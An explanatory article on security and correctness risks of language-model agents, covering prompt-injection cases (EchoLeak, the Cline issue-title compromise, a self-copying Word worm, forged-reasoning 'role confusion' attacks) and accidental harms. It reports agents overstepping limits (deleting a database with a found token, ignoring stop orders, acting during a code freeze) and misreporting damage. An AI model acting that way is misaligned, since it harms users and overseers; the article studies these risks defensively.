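# Security and correctness risks of language models built into software tools, and whether safeguards reduce those risks or move them

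## What changes when a language model can act through software?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people first used one as a chatbot. They typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Software companies have since built the same kind of model into mail clients, web browsers, programming tools and business systems. In these products, other software acts on the model's output, so a line of generated text can delete a file, send a message or pay a bill.

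Software tools with built-in language models can fail in two ways. An outsider can take control of them by planting text, or they can do the wrong thing without any outsider involved. Vendors have added safeguards such as extra training, filters, tighter permissions and requests for a person's approval. It is an open question whether these safeguards reduce the total harm or move some of it to another weakness, time or person.

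A language model by itself cannot edit files, run tests or remember a previous session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, supplies those abilities. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. The harness builds the text the model receives, runs the operations the model requests, and applies permissions. An *agent* is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, in which the model reads, chooses an action and receives the result.

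The choice of harness can greatly change a model's results. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in a harness called OpenCode and 12% in another, Cursor. The two runs may not have used equal computing power, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. They also cite OpenAI's own preliminary finding, from a single evaluation, that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a released product's harness and instructions, compared with a research set-up. Despite these limits, both results are reasons to name the surrounding software when describing how safe a model is.

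### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "deal with the invoices in my inbox" into a mail assistant. This assistant is invented, but real ones have similar powers. Microsoft lists archiving, deleting and moving messages, and creating inbox rules, among the things that Copilot in Outlook does on a typed command. In March 2026 Microsoft also began rolling out a version that takes the user from a request to a sent email inside the chat. The invented assistant can schedule payments too. It works through the request like this:

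1. The harness builds the *context window*, the single sequence of text from which the model produces its next output. It puts in the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (search the mail, open a message, move it, send one, schedule a payment) and the user's sentence.
2. The model produces a *tool call*: structured output that names a tool and the values to run it with. Here it might name the search tool and the word "invoice".
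3. The harness checks the tool call against its permissions and runs the search on the mail server.
4. The harness adds the result to the context window, say fourteen messages with their full text.
5. The model produces its next output from this longer text. It may be a tool call that opens an attachment, schedules a payment or files a message. The loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply with no tool call in it: "I paid three invoices and filed the other eleven."

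Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes essentially the same loop and states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model only writes a request. Whether money moves depends on what the harness does with that request, and if the harness runs every valid request, the model's text functions as a command.

Two details of the loop matter for almost everything that can go wrong. The first is that instructions and data share a single sequence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex gives each item of the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The model is meant to apply these priorities, but they don't physically separate instructions from data. When the fourteen messages arrive in step 4, text written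 by suppliers, advertisers and strangers joins the user's request in the same sequence, and any of it can influence the next tool call.

A context window also has a maximum size, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one message, each of which adds text. Bolin explains that once a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex *compacts* it, meaning the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anything left out of that list can no longer affect what the model does.

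### From a wrong sentence to a wrong act

If the model misreads a payment reminder as a new invoice, a chatbot would tell the user "You owe this supplier €900", and the user, who remembers paying, would ignore it. The mail assistant would instead make a tool call to pay the invoice, and the bank would carry it out because the request is valid in form and comes from an authorised account. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that this change turns failures of text generation into "external side effects". They note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

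This can happen even if the model is no worse at reading invoices. With the chatbot, a person could catch the error before it had consequences, but the agent acts before anyone checks, if anyone checks at all. Later steps can also compound the error. After the harness adds "payment scheduled" to the context window, the assistant files the reminder as settled, then perhaps writes to the supplier to confirm.

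In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on keeping advanced AI systems in line with human intentions. Yue had connected the agent, OpenClaw, which ran on a Mac mini, to her mailbox and told it to confirm before acting. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, she described "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox." According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent did not stop despite her repeated orders, and she had to terminate it on the Mac mini itself.

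In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she attributes the failure to compaction. She says the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her original instruction was lost. Her diagnosis is incomplete, because she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed some. Accounts of the damage also differ. The database records an attempt to delete mail, while Windows Central reports that a large part of the inbox was deleted. Compaction is a plausible cause in either case, since her instruction to confirm existed only as text in the context window. A chatbot that lost the same instruction would only have produced an unwanted list of messages to delete.

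### Security failures and correctness failures

The deletion of Yue's mail was a *correctness failure*, meaning that the tool did something no person intended. In a *security failure*, the tool carries out the wishes of someone who has no right to direct it. An attacker could cause one by adding a line to an invoice that tells the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

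A failure is a security failure if someone caused it deliberately and a correctness failure if no one did, so the same act can be either. A payment to the wrong account is a correctness failure if the model confused two suppliers with similar names. It is a security failure if a fraudster sent a forged invoice, even one with no hidden instructions, and the model took it for genuine. The same weakness, poor judgement about which invoices are real, may underlie both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow for this by defining a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that ordinary use can trigger by accident, and an attack as always deliberate.

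Intention matters because it changes how often the weakness causes a failure. Ordinary work triggers it only by accident, while an attacker searches for inputs that make the assistant fail and can keep trying. If each of 100 different messages has an independent 1% chance of fooling the assistant, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An error can also give an attacker an opening. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Eriksen traced one such case. In October 2025, someone added 47 "skills", which are instruction files for agents, to a public code repository. A language model had written them. At least two told the agent to run a software package called react-codeshift, which had never existed. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other programmers copied the files, in one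 case translated into Japanese, until 237 repositories contained the instruction.

Until then, this was only a correctness failure, because an agent that followed the instruction would find no package to install. But npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, gives an unused name to whoever claims it first. On January 14, 2026, Eriksen claimed react-codeshift and published an empty package under it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automatic copying and scanning, and one to four on each of the next five days. He thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skill files. His inference rests on less than a week of download counts, but it is reasonable because, by his account, downloads under an unused name normally drop to zero after the first day. If a criminal had claimed the name first, the same command would have fetched the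 criminal's code.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented 104 of these names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Yet of 2,282 invented names, only 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one of those registrations carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also reserve such names. Because attackers seldom exploit these errors, the error rate alone would overstate the danger, but counting only attacks would miss the many names that are still open to registration.

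### Risk as a sum

A useful measure of risk has to hold both of those counts, along with the damage done. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the three for each failure path, meaning each distinct route from a starting situation to a harm, and then add up the paths:

$$R = \sum_i E_i \times P_i \times H_i$$

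Here $E_i$ is the *exposure*, the number of occasions in a given period when failure $i$ could happen. $P_i$ is the probability that the failure happens on such an occasion, and $H_i$ is the average harm when it does. If the mail assistant handles 200 invoices a month, pays one in a thousand twice, and each double payment costs €50 to recover, that path adds €10 a month to the sum.

The invented package shows why the factors should be assessed separately. When someone registers the name, the model's error becomes neither more frequent nor more probable, but the harm changes from a failed command to hostile code on the user's machine. Tests of these tools often report a single probability, such as the share of attacks that succeed, which is of little use for estimating total risk without the exposure and the harm.

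The sum has its own limits. Euros and private letters have no common unit, so somebody must decide how to weigh them against each other. The sum also leaves out any path that nobody has thought of. And its factors are seldom independent. For example, people who find a tool reliable give it more to do, which raises exposure.

A safeguard lowers at least one factor on at least one path, and the risk that remains is the *residual risk*. A *risk shift* occurs when the safeguard also causes or encourages an increase in another risk. An increase that would have happened anyway does not count. The increase may be smaller than the reduction, equal to it or larger, so a safeguard that shifts risk may or may not be worth having. Risk can shift in four directions, and one safeguard may shift it in several at once.

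A safeguard can move risk from one kind of failure to another. A strict spam filter, for example, lowers the risk of fraud but raises the risk of late payment, because it can also send a genuine invoice to the junk folder.

The risk can move to *another component* when a safeguard covers only part of the software, so the same harm can happen by a different route. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits what a program can access, applies to the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

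A shift of risk to *another time* is harder to see in a short test. A password manager saves its owner from forgetting a password every few weeks, but if the owner later forgets the master password, they lose access to every account. Attacks can also be delayed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts an agent's stored memory during a routine web search and influences an unrelated session weeks later, so a test that ended with the first session would record no harm.

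Finally, risk can move to *another person*. If someone sweeps up a broken glass and drops the pieces into a thin bin bag, the kitchen floor is safe, but the refuse collector gets cut. The total risk may not have changed, but it appears much lower if we count only the risk to the household.

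## How can text that a tool reads take control of it?

The mail assistant's context window holds the user's request and a stranger's email in one sequence. In a *prompt injection*, someone with no right to direct the tool writes text that makes the model follow their instructions. The injection is *direct* if the attacker types it into the tool, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal the vendor's standing instructions. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker puts the text in something the tool will read for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. The attacker needs no account with the tool and only has to guess what it will read. The victim has usually asked for something ordinary, like a summary of the morning's mail.

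The software engineer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. Greshake and colleagues first described the indirect form in 2023. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts their demonstration, in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its system rules.

Many people now use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a model misbehave, including *jailbreaking*, in which users persuade a model to break its vendor's rules. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, objects to this wider use. Developers who think the term means getting a napalm recipe from a chatbot tend to dismiss it as the vendor's embarrassment, and may then connect the same model to their customers' email.

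### Why the database fix does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into a template, such as "find the user whose name is ___". If the visitor types a name followed by the right punctuation and a second command, the database may also run the second command, which could delete every user record.

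Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value to look up, whatever it contains. In the post that named prompt injection, Willison hoped for something similar: a model with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

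David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model uses all its text in the same way, to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), whereas a database handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, that line enters the prediction in the same way as the recruiter's own instruction.

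Engineers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. They can make attacks harder, but he thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a complete fix.

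Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attack peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. SQL injection caused a decade of breaches even though it has a dependable remedy, so prompt injection, which has none, could plausibly do worse.

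David C proposes a different comparison, with the *confused deputy*, a program with high privileges that an attacker induces to make a request the attacker could not make directly. Similarly, a thief who can't open a hotel room can ask a porter with a master key to open it, and he gets in if the porter doesn't ask for proof that the room is his. The usual remedy is to check, before acting, whether the person behind the request has the right to make it.

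That check depends on knowing who is behind the request. When the mail assistant's model produces a tool call to forward a bank statement, the harness can detect that the model requested it, but not whether the request came from the user's sentence or from a line in message nine. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the confusion will happen and to limit what the tool can do when it does.

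His argument has a gap, though. A system that only predicts the next token could still, in principle, reliably follow the user's instructions and ignore everyone else's. A properly built harness doesn't let outsiders write the role labels it attaches to text, so a model could learn to give text exactly the authority its label confers. Whether existing models do this has to be tested by experiment.

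### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, ran that experiment by forging a model's own reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning under a separate label before they answer, and training teaches them to act on its conclusions. For each harmful request, the researchers used a second model to write a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning and concluded that policy permitted the request. They added the passage to the user's message without refining it and sent the message once. A model that relied on labels would treat the passage as the user's text and would have no reason to trust it.

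The researchers tested the attack on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, bare requests succeeded at most 4% of the time, and published results for standard jailbreaks were just as low. With the forged reasoning, the success rate rose above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. Versions of the attack also succeeded 74% to 92% of the time on three models from other companies.

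The style of the forgeries mattered much more than the quality of their arguments. Forgeries that permitted a request for an absurd reason, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded about as often as those that gave a plausible reason (60% against 63%). But when a second model rephrased the forgeries, keeping each argument but removing the turns of phrase typical of the target's reasoning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The second model may have changed more than style, but a loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain the drop, given how often the absurd reasons worked.

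In all of these tests the user was the attacker. To test indirect attacks, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command line and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page. Each of the 100 Wikipedia pages they used contained a hidden command to upload the file. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of runs on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In one run that the researchers print in full, the agent sent the secrets even though the user's request had warned it about malicious commands in the page.

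The researchers also looked inside four open models using *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it has assigned to a text. They trained the probes on the same texts under all five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output), so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is how a planted command reaches an agent. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, which suggests that the label alone does not determine the role a model assigns.

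Position in the text also has an effect. The further the vendor's standing instructions ran on, the less they registered as system text, and extra system labels along the way made no difference. This could explain an earlier finding that models follow standing instructions less faithfully when those instructions are long.

The fall from 61% to 10% was for forged reasoning, a rather unusual attack. Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary planted commands, keeping the command the same and changing its framing. They wrote 212 framings, some of which declared that the text came from the user, and sampled 1,000 attempts. They sorted the attempts by how strongly the probes registered the command as user text. 2% of attempts succeeded in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The framings differed in many ways, so this is weaker evidence of a cause than the rephrasing test, but the relationship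 held among framings that declared the same role.

The probes in these experiments covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the attacks targeted models that are now well behind the leading ones. The researchers expect further training to teach models to flag forged reasoning. Training has generally made models more resistant to attack. Willison noted in June 2026 that some 6,000 emailed attempts had failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. But a model can resist an attack because the attack resembles ones from its training, without getting any better at telling who wrote the text.

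The results from Ye and colleagues fill the gap in David C's argument for the models they tested. The text was labeled, but its style influenced those models more than the labels did.

### From control to damage

An attacker who takes control of a model gains only the powers of the tool it is built into. David C tells designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. In the risk sum, how easily the model can be confused affects the probability of a failure, and the tool's authority largely determines the harm.

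Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a quick test for the risk of data theft. Willison warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The invented mail assistant has all three, since its mailbox holds years of private correspondence, accepts messages from strangers, and has a send button. Removing the send button would not be enough, because a program that loads a web image has to request an address, and that address can contain stolen text. A link that the user clicks can carry data out in the same way.

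Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files, met all three conditions in January 2025. It could read whatever its user could read, including email from outside the company. It could not send email on its own, but its answers could contain links and images. Researchers at Aim Security used that combination to build an attack called EchoLeak.

In Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, the attacker sent an employee an email that read like routine business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal material. Copilot followed instructions in the email and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee hadn't clicked on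 anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft had three safeguards, but the attack got past all of them. A filter checked for injected instructions, but it missed the email because of its ordinary tone. Microsoft also removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the link remover missed one way of writing a link. Finally, it allowed images to load only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

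Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from a product in use. The only known users of the attack were the researchers, and Willison lists more than a dozen earlier examples of such flaws in released products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He adds that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The model could still follow a planted instruction, but it could no longer send the data out by that route.

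### Damage outside the trifecta

A tool can pass Willison's test and still help an attacker a great deal. Cline, a company that makes an AI programming assistant, learned this from a bot it set up in December 2025. The bot used Claude to read and sort every new *issue* (a bug report or request) on Cline's public page on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The bot could run commands on a temporary machine. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

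Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the weakness in this arrangement. The bot's machine shared a *cache*, a store of files kept for reuse, with the job that built new releases each night, and that job did hold the credentials. An attacker who controlled the bot could leave corrupted files in the cache for the nightly job to pick up. Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this and reported it on January 1, 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published his findings on February 9. It then removed the bot within half an hour and began cancelling the exposed credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for the npm registry.

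Someone else had probably gained access by then. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from late January whose title contained a planted instruction. The instruction's wording matched a test that Khan had left in a public repository. On February 17, somebody used the npm credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline. It also installed OpenClaw, the agent that began deleting Summer Yue's inbox the same month. The release stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, some of which may have been automatic.

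The thief probably obtained the credential through prompt injection, given the recovered issue and its timing. *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an analysis by the security company SafeDep, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief obtained it.

Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that no user data leaked. But the intruder could have used the same credential to publish malicious code, so only luck or the intruder's restraint prevented worse harm. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a demonstration better than a criminal campaign. Cline concluded that its bot's set-up was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. The bot's listed permissions were modest, but its real authority included whatever other programs would later do with the files it left behind.

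Stealing data requires a way to send it out, but an attacker can falsify a document without one. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), by the researcher Håkon Måløy, describes an attack on Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents from the user's source files. Måløy hid instructions in a source file. Copilot followed them, altered the document, and copied the hidden instructions into it. If a colleague later gave Copilot that document as a source, Copilot could follow the instructions again and copy them into another document, even if the original file was gone. Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a compromised website and drafts a financial report from it. The report then contains wrong figures, and later reports based on it may contain them too.

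In this case, Copilot could only read the files supplied to it and write to the document on the screen. The instructions could still spread without Copilot contacting the attacker or anyone else, because employees routinely share documents. Programmers call code that copies itself from place to place a *worm*, and researchers had already demonstrated worms made of instructions in AI email assistants. A worm is worse than a single bad document because every infected report creates new opportunities for the same failure.

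Microsoft's attempts at a fix did not stop the attack, as one would expect from David C's argument. Måløy reported it on March 6, 2026. In early April, Microsoft released a new editing feature that blocked his original wording. The day he confirmed this, he got the attack working again by changing the task in the hidden instructions to manipulating financial figures. On July 14, Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later, he reproduced the attack, including its self-copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6.

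Måløy went public on July 28, after 144 days, and left out the text of the attack because it still worked. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that the two fixes had not closed the underlying flaw. Microsoft's first fix dealt with only one phrasing, so Måløy could get around it by rewording the attack. By contrast, a programmer who uses parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's next phrasing.

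Måløy's evidence comes from tests. In a real office, the spread of such a worm would depend on how often people fed Copilot's documents back into Copilot and how often the instructions survived the copying.

### When asking was enough

Meta's support bot gave hackers access to Instagram accounts when they asked for it. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which a hacker gives the bot a target's username and a new email address, and asks it to link the two. The hacker didn't plant text in a document or imitate a privileged role. The reports appeared as hijackers were taking over prominent accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

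The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the start of the breach to April 17. Meta discovered it on May 31. Intruders could have read direct messages and contact details, though *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta did not know what they had looked at. The true number of victims may be somewhat lower, because Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count for that state an upper bound and explains that some of the people who logged in after a reset may have been the real owners. The intruders could not get into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

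In the same letter, Meta says the AI tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code, which sent the reset link without checking that the email address belonged to the account. Meta is right that the check belonged there. Even a model that perfectly resisted planted instructions would have made the same request, since the person in the conversation was its legitimate user and had asked for something the tool was built to provide. But the claim that the tool worked properly is harder to accept, because a support tool consists of both the model and the software that carries out its requests, and together they gave strangers control of accounts.

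Willison (2026) thought the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, but it is a confused deputy problem. The bot had authority over accounts that the hackers did not, and it used that authority for them because the system did not require proof. The old remedy for confused deputies therefore works here. Meta disabled the tool and said that, before relaunching it, it would make the software check the address against the one on file before any reset. The wording of a request does not affect the result of that check. Based on public information, the lack of this check harmed more people than EchoLeak, the Cline release and the Word worm combined.

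## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

A tool can do serious damage even when everything in its context window comes from its user or from files the user trusts. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and needlessly duplicated other services. It never checked the size of the data or the price, and gave no warning. The developer discovered the mistake six months later, from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

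*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) counts this among 547 failures of programming tools during ordinary work. Much of the systematic evidence on such failures concerns programming tools, because their users complain in public and some publish their logs. Mail and payment assistants run in the same kind of loop, so they probably fail in similar ways, though perhaps at different rates.

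### Bug reports and session logs

Al Hasan and Biswas found the 547 failures by filtering 16,586 issues from the public pages of 13 AI systems. They used votes from three language models to narrow these to 789 that seemed to describe a safety failure, and human readers confirmed 547. One failure could fall into several categories. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 cases, destroyed data or code without permission in 134, and got around an access restriction in 100. The researchers rated the severity of 326 failures, nearly 60%, as high or critical, meaning that the harm was irreversible or took extensive manual work to repair.

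In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked only at damage to files. ("YOLO mode" lets an agent act without asking the user.) They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 and measured the impact in 207 of them. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these 207 reports, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to undo.

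Those figures include attacks as well as accidents. Of the 207 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and the other 49 describe an attack that somebody showed to be possible. The demonstrated attacks probably account for a good part of the leaked secrets, so the shares for overwriting and deletion are a better guide to what happens without an attacker.

Bug reports can't show how often agents fail, because nobody files one about a session that went well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines 20,574 whole sessions from developers who had published their conversations with agents. A language model searched each session for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed findings that the conversation didn't support. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of those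 200 genuine.

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, or 0.07%.

The severity figures of nearly 60% and 0.07% differ partly because the studies define severity differently, but mainly because they gathered cases differently. A developer who loses a month of work is far more likely to file a bug report than one who had to repeat an instruction, whereas session logs record both. For the risk sum, the bug reports show how large the harm can be, and the logs give a rough idea of how often it occurs.

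Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, a million sessions would produce more than 500 cases of hard-to-repair damage, enough for many reports in bug trackers even if most developers never see a case themselves. The true rate could well be higher. The logs leave out damage that a developer discovered after the session or repaired without comment, and they come from people who chose to publish their work. The language model that graded severity also agreed with the experts' grade only 64% of the time.

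Al Hasan and Biswas's data do not establish their conclusion that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy. Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65% of their cases, but developers may ask for those jobs most often, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate failure rates per task. The severity of the failures is better evidence. About two thirds of the failures in bug fixing and configuration were of high or critical severity, compared with less than half in documentation and optimisation. That difference makes sense, because an agent needs more power to change a system's configuration than to describe it, but it is modest enough that reporting habits could explain some of it.

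### A false picture of the machine

A model's only information about the computer it works on is the text that the harness supplies. When that text leaves something out, the model's next output still has to rely on an assumption. That assumption tends to be whatever is usual, which is right most of the time.

In September 2026, an agent deleted about 48,000 files because of one such assumption. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a project to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent completed most of its tasks. One task was to rebuild a testing environment that contained *junctions*, Windows entries that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files, and deleted those too. The deletion took less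 than two minutes and also wrecked the project's Git repository, the store of earlier versions that a programmer would normally use to recover lost files. Developers who discussed the case on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup.

Each deletion would have been reasonable if the junctions had been folders, as the agent assumed. That mistake led to 48,000 wrong deletions, and the agent had no reason to become more careful after the first thousand. Someone watching might not have noticed either, since clearing out an old test environment is a routine part of rebuilding it.

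Other false assumptions concern even smaller details. Zhong and colleagues found an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems, that character means the user's home directory unless the command marks it as a literal name. The agent didn't mark it, so it deleted the home directory. In another report, a command with faulty quotation marks wiped a whole drive.

An agent can also get wrong information from the user's own files. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of examining the current code. It wrongly concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild the system.

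After an agent causes damage, its picture of the system often remains wrong. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent announced that "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A command that deletes the wrong thing often finishes without an error message, so the harness adds no sign of the problem to the context window.

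### Guessing instead of asking

Sometimes an agent receives a sign that something is wrong and could stop to ask. PocketOS, a small company, lost its live database when an agent kept going despite such a sign.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026 its founder was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* sets out what happened:

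1. The founder gave the agent a routine task in a *staging environment*, a practice area separate from the live system.
2. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It went looking for a fix instead of asking.
3. It found an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to an online service, in an unrelated file. The token carried full power over data at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, including the power to destroy it.
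4. The agent used the token to send Railway a deletion request. It sent the request through an older entry point, which skipped a safety check that Railway's newer tools have.
5. Railway deleted the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were on the same volume, so they went too.

An AI coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab prints the request, a single command containing the token, the volume's identifier and an operation called "volumeDelete". Railway warns in its documentation that backups "protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually restored the data and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI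 agent that deleted company's entire database*, applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), the founder reports that the agent wrote that it had guessed. This confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked to explain itself reads the record of the session and writes a plausible explanation, as it would for someone else's session. The sequence of actions is more informative. The agent responded to an unexpected mismatch, which the founder could have cleared up in a sentence, by destroying a volume.

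The guess led to this loss only because somebody had left a powerful token in a file, Railway's older entry point lacked a check, and the backups were lost along with the data. Such combinations are common. Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a factor in 168 of their 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's approval habits in 105, with many reports counted under more than one factor.

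Most guesses are much less dramatic. In 27% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent acted on a wrong reading of what the developer wanted. In 44% of those, the developer had left something important out of the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. When agents misdiagnosed a technical problem, the most common cause (41%) was acting before gathering enough information.

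It would be easy to conclude that agents should ask more. But the same logs contain developers who told the agent to stop asking for confirmation and then complained when it asked again. A useful question reaches the user at the moment when a wrong guess would be expensive, and recognising that moment takes some of the knowledge that the agent lacks. (Requests for approval, which the harness makes according to fixed rules, have problems of their own.)

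### Going beyond the task

An agent can understand a request correctly and still do more than the user allowed. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database. Al Hasan and Biswas note that it did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, after running commands that nobody had authorised. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, put the loss at more than 1,200 records. Unlike the developer who asked for pagination, this user had not left the agent to guess what was allowed, because a freeze forbids all changes.

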